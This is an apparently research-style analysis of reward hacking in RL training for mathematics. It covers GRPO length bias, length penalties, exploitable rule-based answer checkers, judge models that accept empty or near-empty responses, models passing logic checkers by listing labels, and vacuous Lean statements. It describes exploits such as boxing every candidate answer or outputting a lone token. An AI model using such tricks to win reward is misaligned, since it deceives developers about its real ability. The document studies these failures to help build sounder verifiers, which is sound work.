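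In a group with three right answers out of eight, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.775. Dividing this by the answer's length gives each token −0.00155 if the answer is 500 tokens long and −0.000155 if it is 5,000. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an unbiased update would apply the full advantage to every token. Dividing by length makes the penalty on the long wrong answer ten times too weak relative to the penalty on the short one. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers faster, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long.

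For right answers, the same division favours brief solutions. At an advantage of +1.29, each token of a 500-token solution gets ten times as much reinforcement as each token of a 5,000-token one.

Liu and colleagues propose a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by the same constant for every response, such as the maximum length, and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the weight per token for the same group with a constant of 8,000. Only comparisons within a column matter, because developers can rescale the whole update.

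| Response | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | +0.00258 | +0.000078 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | +0.000258 | +0.000078 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.00155 | −0.000047 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.000155 | −0.000047 |

The second change also affects lucky answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves, and less to the more informative ones it solves about half the time. Under GRPO, a flawed solution that is the only success among eight rollouts gets about twice the advantage it would get as one of three successes. Under Dr. GRPO, it gets 1.4 times the advantage (0.875 against 0.625).

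Liu and colleagues compared the two formulas on Qwen2.5-1.5B with problems from MATH. Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older training algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it.

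Later researchers agree that the bias exists but not on how much it explains. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that responses grow mainly because the algorithm gives every token equal credit and then scales by length, not because the model learns to reflect. The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the scaling plays a smaller role, since length still rose with the reward after they removed the scaling. Their experiment can't settle the role of equal credit, because Dr. GRPO also treats all tokens of a response alike.

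The bias seems to affect length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only the correct rollouts with training on only the incorrect ones, and repeats the comparison with the unbiased formula. The performance trends stayed the same. Responses also do not always grow longer under GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses became shorter when Xin and colleagues trained it on the correctness reward.

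The extra length is a side effect and not an exploit, because a 5,000-token wrong answer earns 0, just as a 500-token one does. It does slow responses and mislead researchers who read length as evidence of deeper reasoning.

### Rewards for long responses

Adding a length term to the reward can create an exploit. Xin and colleagues tested an earlier proposal that adds the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to the correctness reward. A wrong response of maximum length then receives a reward of 1, about the same as a very short correct one. By step 54, 52.9% of responses had reached the maximum length, and accuracy had dropped severely.

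Xin and colleagues' own length reward peaks at half the maximum length and falls beyond that. Training with this reward and the format reward, without reference answers, brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for the correctness reward. The combination did worse than the correctness reward on three of the six models. Some responses also repeated phrases, which the researchers suspect was a way to collect the length reward.

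### Penalties that reward skipped steps

More often, developers want shorter responses. A length limit acts as a penalty, because a response cut off before its final answer scores 0 even if its working was sound. Gupta and Joshi cite the DAPO training recipe for the view that this penalty adds noise to the reward. The noise affects only long responses, so a model can avoid it by wasting fewer words or by leaving out steps that the argument needs. Instead of scoring cut-off responses 0, developers can leave them out of the update, which helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

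Kimi k1.5 used an explicit penalty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, give the formula, which compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response gets 1 plus this term, and a wrong response gets the term only when it is negative. Developers can multiply the term by a weight.

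With a length penalty weight of 1, the shortest response in the group earns 1.5 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while the longest earns 0.5 or −0.5. If the longest is a full derivation that succeeds 80% of the time, it earns an average of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the shortest is a bare guess, it earns the same average by being right only 20% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the guess would have to be right about 71% of the time, so a small penalty is much safer.

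Wang and colleagues trained models with this term and with a "cosine" reward, which varies smoothly with length. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one, GPQA, in graduate-level science.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 39.3% | 745 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With Kimi's term | 35.9% | 424 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With the cosine term | 33.7% | 463 |
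| Llama-3.1-8B | Correctness only | 15.9% | 697 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With Kimi's term | 13.3% | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the cosine term | 9.5% | 9 |

Nine tokens is barely enough for a boxed answer. On GPQA, where each question has four options, this Llama model scored 25.8%, about the same as random guessing. On MATH-500 it scored 10.0%, down from 28.8% with the correctness reward alone. The model had learned to earn the brevity reward by leaving out its working, which is an exploit even when an answer happens to be right.

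Wang and colleagues propose rewarding conciseness only when the answer is correct, and they score conciseness with a trained model instead of counting tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, this gave 42.5% accuracy with 597 tokens per response. A short wrong answer no longer receives any reward, but the scheme still depends on the scorer distinguishing a concise argument from an incomplete one.

One of their examples shows how far a penalty can shorten a solution without changing the answer. Asked to solve x²/(x − 3)² ≥ 0, a model trained on correctness alone wrote a three-part analysis. With Kimi's term, the model wrote two sentences, noting that the numerator is never negative and that the denominator is positive except at x = 3. This is a complete proof and better than the longer version. With the cosine term, the model wrote only the boxed answer, all real numbers except 3. Wang and colleagues call this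 rote memorisation, but the problem is easy enough that the model could have solved it without writing anything down.

They measured accuracy and length but didn't grade the steps, so their results don't show how often the shorter solutions left a gap in the argument. A grader who marks only false statements would find no errors in a bare boxed answer. That grader could report that a length penalty had eliminated flawed reasoning when it had removed all the written reasoning.

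## Which wrong answers do rule-based checkers accept?

A rule-based checker extracts the answer, tidies it and compares it with the reference as text, a number or a symbolic expression. At each stage the developer must decide which differences to ignore, but a difference that doesn't matter in one problem can make an answer wrong in another.

### Finding the answer

The crudest extractor accepts a number wherever it occurs. Suppose the question is 17 + 25, and a response reads "42 looks tempting, but the final answer is 41." An extractor that takes the first number extracts 42, and the response passes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists this among short, realistic checker bugs, along with accepting unmarked answers and ignoring contradictory ones.

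A checker that requires a marked answer, such as a box, rejects that response. But if it accepts a response when any of several boxes matches, a model can guarantee the reward in the problem about 1/a + 1/b = 1/12 by boxing all eleven even numbers from 2 to 22. Reading only the last box prevents this, although a response that boxes 12 and later 14 still gets the full reward despite contradicting itself.

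Another lenient choice is to accept a partial match. If a question asks for both solutions of x² − 6x + 5 = 0, the reference might be "1, 5", and a checker that looks for the model's answer inside the reference accepts 1 alone. A checker that looks for the reference inside the model's answer also accepts wrong answers. If the reference is 5, it accepts "1 or 5" and 15.

Even without such bugs, the choice of extractor can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

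### Comparing it with the reference

Cleaning up an answer before comparing it can make a checker accept a wrong one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, note that rules struggle to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". Stripping the units leaves 180 and 3, which still don't match, and it makes the checker accept "3 minutes" when the correct answer is "3 hours".

After this clean-up, comparing the two answers as text is the safest option, because a wrong answer can pass only if the clean-up removed something that mattered. However, equivalent answers written differently, such as 0.5 and 1/2, don't match.

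Comparing them as numbers solves that problem but needs a tolerance, since models round their decimals. One checker in Xin's audit accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 1/10,000

For a whole number that is off by one, the left side is 1 divided by the reference. That is slightly too large when the reference is 9,999 and just small enough when it is 10,000, so off-by-one answers pass exactly when the reference is 10,000 or more. The accepted range widens as the reference grows, and with a reference of 100,000, any of the 21 whole numbers from 99,990 to 100,010 will pass.

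Ordinary mistakes fall within that range. If a model counts the multiples of 7 up to 100,000 and wrongly rounds up, it gets 14,286 instead of 14,285, and this checker accepts the answer even though no second error cancels the first. In the problem about the longest tour through 1,038 points, a model that used the formula 2m² − 2m, omitting the final + 2, would get 537,684 instead of 537,686 and also pass.

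The tolerance also makes large answers less effective against guessing. Above 10,000, doubling the reference answer roughly doubles the number of whole numbers that pass, so larger answers are hardly any harder to guess.

A checker with a fixed tolerance can accept a wrong answer when the correct answer is very small. For example, the chance that 21 fair coins all land heads is about 0.00000048, so a checker that allows an error of one millionth accepts 0.

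Symbolic comparison avoids tolerances, but an expression can equal the reference without answering the question. If the task is to factor x² − 6x + 5, the reference (x − 1)(x − 5) equals the original expression, so a model can pass by copying that expression into the answer box. The rule that accepts 12/2 for 6 also accepts "17 × 23" as the answer to 17 × 23.

Comparing two formulas at sample values takes less computation than proving them equal, but is more likely to accept a wrong answer. In the problem about regions of a circle, a checker that tries one to five points would accept 2ⁿ⁻¹, which fails at six.

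### Four checkers on the same answers

Xin's September 2026 audit tests real checkers by applying 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. Nobody has to judge individual cases, because the kind of change determines whether the checker should accept the new answer. A checker makes an error if it rejects an answer after a change that preserves its meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction as a decimal, or accepts one after a change that alters its meaning, such as moving a whole number by one.

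The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two are configurations of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library; one reads LaTeX and the other reads only plain expressions. The third is a string comparison that comes from the DeepSeekMath project. The fourth is a cascade that tries exact text matching, then numeric comparison, then symbolic comparison.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Off-by-one answers accepted, reference below 10,000 | Off-by-one answers accepted, reference 10,000 or more |
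|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 0% | 0% |

Only the cascade makes the tolerance error. It accepts off-by-one answers in 206 of 1,287 test cases (16.0%), exactly those in which the reference is 10,000 or more. The rate would be zero on AIME answers, which stop at 999. The cascade is also the only one of the four checkers for which Xin cites no published source, so it is unclear how many training runs have used a checker like it.

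The range from 53.8% to 95.2% compares checkers on somewhat different sets of answers, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. The string comparison's score therefore excludes sets and unreduced fractions, although the string comparison rejected all 2,696 of those rewrites. Xin reports the excluded kinds separately, and adding them back scores every checker on the same 31,266 rewrites. The range is then about 42% to 87%, and the string comparison is level with the cascade.

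The checkers also reject correct answers for different reasons. The cascade correctly judged every rewrite it could read, but it could not read the other 12.7%. For Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejects. The string comparison accepted no answer still in its box, because it relies on a separate extractor to remove the box. A developer who forgot to add the extractor would give zero reward for every correct boxed answer.

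These rates depend on how often Xin applied each change. They show which forms of answer a checker fails on, but not how often it would fail on the output of real models, which don't put stray line breaks after half of their answers. The audit also involved no training.

### A checker built to fail

In a June 2026 study, Ray searched harder for false accepts by using fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many odd inputs to see which ones it mishandles. Ray wrote a deliberately lenient checker and tested it on simple arithmetic questions, with 120 wrong responses among the 200 generated per run. Over ten runs, the checker accepted 83% of the wrong responses. Ray then added stricter rules one at a time.

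| Version of the checker | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Takes the first number in the text | 100 of 120 |
| Requires a marked final answer | 28 of 120 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 of 120 |
| Also compares numbers tightly | 0 of 120 |

Requiring a marked answer eliminated most of the wrong acceptances. The contradiction rule eliminated none, perhaps because the marker rule had already caught the contradictory responses, and it might have eliminated some if it had been applied first. The final count of zero applies only to these generated cases. Ray's cases also include wrong reasoning followed by a correct final answer, and no version of the checker checks the reasoning.

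Ray also ran 100 of the cases through existing software. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All ten were what Ray calls partial answers, in which the reference value appears in the prose but not in the marked form that Ray's strict checker requires. Math-Verify doesn't require that form, so the ten cases reflect different rules about what counts as giving an answer and don't show Math-Verify mistaking one number for another. A checker built on SymPy, an open-source algebra system, accepted the same 40 correct responses and none of the 60 wrong ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify.

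The 83% comes from testing a deliberately exploitable checker on responses written to fool it, both designed by Ray. It helps identify which rules matter, but it does not estimate how often false accepts happen in training.

### On real responses, most errors are rejections

Huang and colleagues tested three open-source checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to problems from four training sets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 examples. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99 for every checker and dataset. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. The simplest checker, which mainly matches strings, had the lowest recall.

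The rejected answers include 45° for a question that asked for an angle, where the reference was π/4. Another was n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, where the reference was written as the binomial coefficient C(n, 4). Gupta and Joshi report the same pattern from another study, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

A checker with high precision can still accept a large share of wrong answers, because precision also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a checker with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.99 grades 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct. It accepts 810 correct answers and about 8 wrong ones, which is 8% of the 100 wrong answers. If another model gets only 50 of 1,000 problems right, a checker with the same recall and false-accept rate accepts 45 correct answers and about 78 wrong ones, so most of its rewards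 go to wrong answers. Actual false-accept rates may well be much lower than in this example, since several of the measured precisions round to 1. But a precision measured on a strong model's answers may not hold on problems that the model rarely solves.

False rejects seem to become more common as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that checkers had lower recall on stronger models' answers, which they attribute to complex problems that only those models can solve. False rejects also accumulate during training. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, the share of training problems with at least one wrongly rejected rollout reached 46.7% for one model and 50.5% for the other.

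These errors cluster by problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a second paper by Xin, reports a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on rollouts for the same problem for a small Qwen model, where 0 would mean independence. A plausible reason is that when the checker can't match the form of the reference answer, it will probably reject every correct rollout in the group, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Gupta and Joshi caution that rollouts for one problem also share its difficulty, which may explain part of the correlation.

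Many competition problems have a plain number as the answer, and rule-based checkers handle those fairly well. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares models trained with rule-based checkers to models trained with judge models, and finds that the choice of checker matters much more when the answers are harder to verify.

### Why fixing one error can cause the other

A developer who wants fewer false rejects has to make the checker ignore more differences, and some of those differences will matter in other problems. Suppose a reference answer is 1.414, rounded from √2. A model's exact answer of √2 differs from it by about 1.5 parts in 10,000, so Xin's cascade would reject that answer at the numerical stage, even though it accepts 10,001 for 10,000. Loosening the tolerance to 2 parts in 10,000 would make the cascade accept √2, but it would also accept 5,001 for 5,000.

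Context causes the same difficulty even when the numbers are not close. In a question about angles, 45° and π/4 are the same answer, but a rule that always treated 45 and π/4 as equal would be wrong for other questions. Similarly, Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions in Xin's audit, which is right for most questions but wrong for one that asks for lowest terms.

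Some repairs, though, reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Ignoring a full stop at the end of an answer removes false rejects and should admit no wrong answers. Comparing whole numbers exactly, while keeping the tolerance for decimals, would remove the off-by-one error without rejecting a correct count. Accepting fewer wrong answers means rejecting more correct ones only where the checker would have to understand the question to know whether a difference matters.

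### Do trained models find the gaps?

A gap in a checker affects training only if the model produces responses that exploit it. Ray tested how hard such gaps are to find by having a simple program try responses from a fixed list of templates. With the lenient checker, the program found a rewarded wrong answer within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all 100. A basic learning algorithm that chose among the templates ended with an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted 17% of its choices. When the strict checker provided the reward, the average reward and the share of choices it accepted were both 0.91. However, the list already contained the exploits, whereas a language model would have to come up with them.

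It also matters whether the wrong answer is easier to produce than the right one. An off-by-one answer usually isn't, because a model has to do nearly all of the work to land within one of 14,285, and the correct answer earns the same reward. The tolerance saves work only when a rough calculation is accurate enough, such as a numerical estimate in place of an exact count. A model has much more to gain from boxing every candidate or copying the question, because the same trick works on many problems.

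*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) supports this distinction in a toy experiment with single-digit multiplication. The checker accepted some wrong answers at a fixed rate, and the experiment varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Training suppressed that answer less as more problems shared it, and did not suppress it at all when every problem shared it.

The best evidence that trained models exploit a rule-based checker comes from logic. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." The checker runs the proposed rule and tests only whether each train gets the right label, so a model can pass by listing the labels ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound"). A checker that tries a formula on only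 five values has the same weakness.

Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran each answer again to catch the lists. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 doesn't. The table gives results for the 250 hardest tasks. The last column adds the other two to give the score the original checker would have reported.

| Model | Found a real rule | Passed with a list or similar shortcut | Accepted by the original checker |
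|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The original checker would have ranked the three models in reverse order. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned more. It took none at low effort, but took 18 on the hardest tasks at medium effort and 59 at high effort. Some answers looked like rules. One from GPT-5 defined an eastbound train as one that has a particular car, or another, and so on, naming each car individually.

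Older OpenAI models such as GPT-4o took no shortcuts, and neither did the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR. But they could only presume how OpenAI trained the GPT-5 family. Two of the three Olmo models known to have had RLVR also took no shortcuts. The third, Olmo 3.1, had more reinforcement learning than its predecessor and took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks.

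A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives firmer evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the original checker as its reward and the other with the check that uses renamed trains. With the original checker, the two scores separated at around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. So training with a rule-based checker can lead a model to exploit it, although they leave open whether this extends to mathematics.

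There is very little direct evidence from training about the extractors and comparison rules used in mathematics, though it is mostly reassuring. Gupta and Joshi report that some models learned to add a box to get past Math-Verify and others answered in Chinese because the checker rejected English, but that both habits only recover reward for answers that were already correct. They suspect that tests on fixed sets of responses understate how often a model in training produces exploitable false accepts, but note that nobody has measured this directly.

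Huang and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model learns to exploit a rule-based checker during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Math-Verify as the checker, and at each checkpoint they also had GPT-4o grade the model's new responses to 1,000 training problems. The Math-Verify and GPT-4o rewards stayed close throughout, whereas the reward from one of their judge models diverged from GPT-4o's. If the model had learned to box every candidate answer, the Math-Verify and GPT-4o rewards would have diverged too. A rarer exploit might not have shown up, because false accepts on a few problems in a thousand would barely change either average, and false rejects would shift the comparison in the opposite direction.

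## Can judge models and formal proof checkers be satisfied without sound mathematics?

A judge model can read the question, so it can accept 45° where the reference is π/4, and it can grade answers written in words. Developers therefore replace rule-based grading with judges, or add a judge to accept correct answers that the rules reject.

The judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and writes yes or no. A yes gives the response a reward of 1.

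On ordinary responses, judges improve the marking. Huang and colleagues tested several judges on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with no training as a judge accepted 59% of the correct answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. For general-verifier, a judge trained for the task, the figures were 86% and 90%. In a separate training comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rule-based marking alone averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding even a weak judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, as a second opinion after the rules raised the average to 57.3%, but training took about a quarter longer.

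But unlike rules, judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In the MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while the rule-based checker accepted none. The judge also rejected 16.2% of correct answers, more than the rule-based checker did. There are exceptions, such as the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which in another study accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

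### Responses that contain no answer

A judge can even accept a response that contains no mathematics. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges ten such responses, including a lone punctuation mark and a phrase that normally introduces a solution. They paired each response with every question in five benchmarks, three of them mathematical. The judges also received the reference answer and instructions to say no if a response was unclear or incomplete.

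The table compares how often each judge accepted these responses with its accuracy on VerifyBench, a test made of ordinary responses.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Near-empty responses accepted, all five benchmarks | Near-empty responses accepted, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 22.1% |
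| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 87.7% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses does little to predict whether it will accept near-empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B was within 1.4 points of o1 on VerifyBench but accepted near-empty responses eleven times as often. The rule-based checker Math-Verify scored only 67% on VerifyBench, which includes answers in words, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick almost any of these judges over it.

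The averages also understate the risk in training, because a model that discovers this trick can settle on whichever response works best. o1's highest acceptance rate for any single response on any benchmark was 37.3%. Zhao and colleagues tested three existing judges trained specifically for marking, and these had lower averages, between 1.1% and 14.3%. Yet general-verifier, which averaged 9.7%, accepted one of the ten responses on 87% of AIME problems.

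All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Increasing model size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Among Qwen2.5 models, the rate was lowest for the smallest, which was also nearly useless as a judge. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of with the response. Given x² − 6x + 5 = 0, a reference of 6 and a blank response, such a judge would work out 6, find that it matches the reference, and accept the blank response. If so, hiding the question should help, and it did: Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0% on AIME problems. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it,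 since a shorter prompt may help for other reasons. Hiding the question also removes the judge's main advantage over rules, because the judge can no longer tell whether 45 means degrees.

The same effect may explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Huang and colleagues tried thirteen kinds of deceptive response, including single symbols and gibberish, and found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% on average. The two studies used different responses and probably different prompts. Huang and colleagues mention adding the question only for judges trained to verify answers, which suggests that the general-purpose judges didn't see it. A false-accept rate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and may no longer hold if the wording changes slightly.

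Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably fix the problem. Zhao and colleagues had judges write out their reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. This lowered the overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised its rate on GSM8K to 95.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the overall rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### When a model in training finds the weakness

Zhao and colleagues began their study after one of their training runs failed. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions collected from the web, using Qwen2.5-72B's judgments as the reward. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses consisted only of the same two-word opening, and nearly all the rest were similar phrases. The judge rated about 90% of the responses correct.

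In Huang and colleagues' run, the reward became misleading only after a long period of normal training. They had fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter judge on examples of correct marking. On fixed tests, this raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. They then used the judge after the rule-based checks to train a 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4o independently mark a fresh set of responses at each checkpoint.

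The two rewards agreed until about step 450. The judge's reward then rose sharply, while GPT-4o's eventually fell steeply and training collapsed. Most of the exploits were either a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text. Even the best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from rules alone. The better-trained judge produced a worse model than the judge it started from.

Running the rule-based checker before the judge offered no protection. In this hybrid design, every response the rules reject goes to the judge, so the combination accepts whatever either of them accepts. The rules always reject a response that is only a single symbol, but the judge can still accept it.

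Training with the original judge, which had not been fine-tuned, produced no such failure. On fixed tests, however, that judge accepted 23.6% of responses made of a few empty symbols, not far below the 29.5% that the fine-tuned version accepted. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find the exploit, though the lack of failure may also have been luck.

Whether training against a judge model collapses seems to depend partly on chance. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a half-billion-parameter model ten times on the same 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, changing only the random seed. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. A single run without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

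Li and colleagues count a run as "collapsed" if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 responses, a low threshold of 2.5%. The MATH runs averaged 655 false accepts, but Gupta and Joshi give the median as 168, so a few runs must have had far more than the rest. Across both datasets, 88% of the false accepts were completely empty responses.

A small model may learn to write nothing because empty responses can earn more reward than attempts to solve the problems. Suppose a judge accepts empty responses 30% of the time. A model that solves 15% of the problems, about the accuracy Li and colleagues measured, can double its average reward by submitting only empty responses, while a model that solves 60% would halve its reward. This fits the results when Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false accepts, all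 below the threshold for collapse. The stronger model could still gain reward by exploiting the judge on the problems it couldn't solve.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. The experimenters planted a flaw in an arithmetic checker so that it accepted any response containing a certain word. The accuracy of the model trained with this checker fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without the flaw. When a planted flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, presumably because solving the problems earned more reward.

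GRPO can make the change sudden. If only one response in a group of four passes, its advantage is +1.73. An empty response is a single end-of-text token. In the version of GRPO that divides by response length, that token gets the full +1.73, while each token of an accepted 500-token solution gets about +0.0035.

The formula may also explain why the model doesn't recover. Gupta and Joshi report that the runs settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. Once all the responses to a problem are empty, a judge that gives identical responses identical verdicts accepts or rejects all of them. Either way, every advantage is zero, so the reward gives the model no incentive to return to mathematics.

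Unfinished solutions can also fool a judge. When Li and colleagues used general-verifier as the judge, all five runs collapsed. The small model wrote solutions that broke off before giving an answer, and the judge invented answers for them and marked them correct. General-verifier had been the most accurate judge in the tests by Huang and colleagues and the hardest to fool in Li and colleagues' fixed tests, where it wrongly accepted less than 4% of responses on every dataset.

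A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses still matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the trained model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But the judge in the run that ended in 94% identical openings scored 94.3% on VerifyBench. Accuracy tests use the kinds of response that models normally write, and a model in training can start writing other kinds.

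### Judges that read the whole argument

All the judges so far compare a final answer with a reference, so even a perfect one would reward a flawed positive. A developer who wants sound reasoning can have the judge assess the argument instead. This is much harder because there may be no reference argument to compare it with and the errors can be subtle.

Kong and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs, at undergraduate and doctoral level, for the judging part of ADVANCEDMATHBENCH. They asked eleven judge models, several of them released in 2026, whether each proof was valid. The table gives results for four of the judges. The last column counts a rejection only if another model decided that the judge's explanation matched the experts' account of what was wrong.

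| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

In a batch with equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs, about a quarter of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be invalid, as would about two-fifths of those Claude Opus 4.8 accepted. These error rates are probably higher than they would be on typical proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which one model's repeated verdicts disagreed and dropped the easy ones. But a model trained against a judge is likely to produce more of these hard-to-judge proofs, since obviously bad ones get no reward.

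A model that writes proofs well may still judge them poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate proofs, but it rejected the smallest share of invalid proofs among the eleven judges. GPT-5.5 often rejected invalid proofs without correctly explaining the error, so some of its correct verdicts rest on faulty reasoning, much like a flawed positive.

Wrong answers from stronger models can also be harder for a judge to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong responses caught by a judge without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them improved. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests because the judges make similar mistakes. The paper also cites a study in which nine leading judges provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

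### What a formal proof checker certifies

A formal proof checker rejects invalid steps even when they look plausible. Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks whether each inference follows from the axioms, the stated assumptions and earlier results. In training, the developer supplies a statement in Lean, the model writes a proof, and the reward is 1 if Lean accepts it.

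A formal proof checker blocks most ways of earning a reward without sound mathematics. If a proof claims that x² − 6x + 5 equals (x − 2)(x − 4), the kernel rejects that step, even if a later error would have cancelled it. A correct guess earns no reward without a derivation, and a miracle step fails because it doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

Gupta and Joshi mention an earlier survey, by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which presents verifiable rewards as nearly eliminating reward hacking because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. That may be true of the proof checker's kernel, but the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

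### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose we want a proof that 1 and 5 are the only whole numbers that solve x² − 6x + 5 = 0. A plausible Lean version is

```
theorem roots (x : ℕ) (h : x^2 - 6*x + 5 = 0) : x = 1 ∨ x = 5
```

The first bracket introduces x as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second is the assumption that x solves the equation. The part after the last colon is the claim that x equals 1 or 5.

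The statement looks right but is only trivially true, because no x satisfies its assumption. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero, and 1 − 6 gives 0. The left side of the equation is therefore 0 + 5 = 5 at x = 1, and it is also 5 at x = 5. For every x, the subtraction gives at least 0, so the left side is at least 5.

Any statement follows from an assumption that can't be true. A proof needs only the fact that a natural number plus 5 is never 0, and the kernel will rightly accept it without any factoring. The same short proof would also establish that every solution is 73.

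The mistake can also make a true result unprovable. If the problem asked for a proof that the equation has a solution, the Lean version with natural numbers would be false, so no model could earn the reward. Replacing ℕ with ℝ, the real numbers, fixes both versions.

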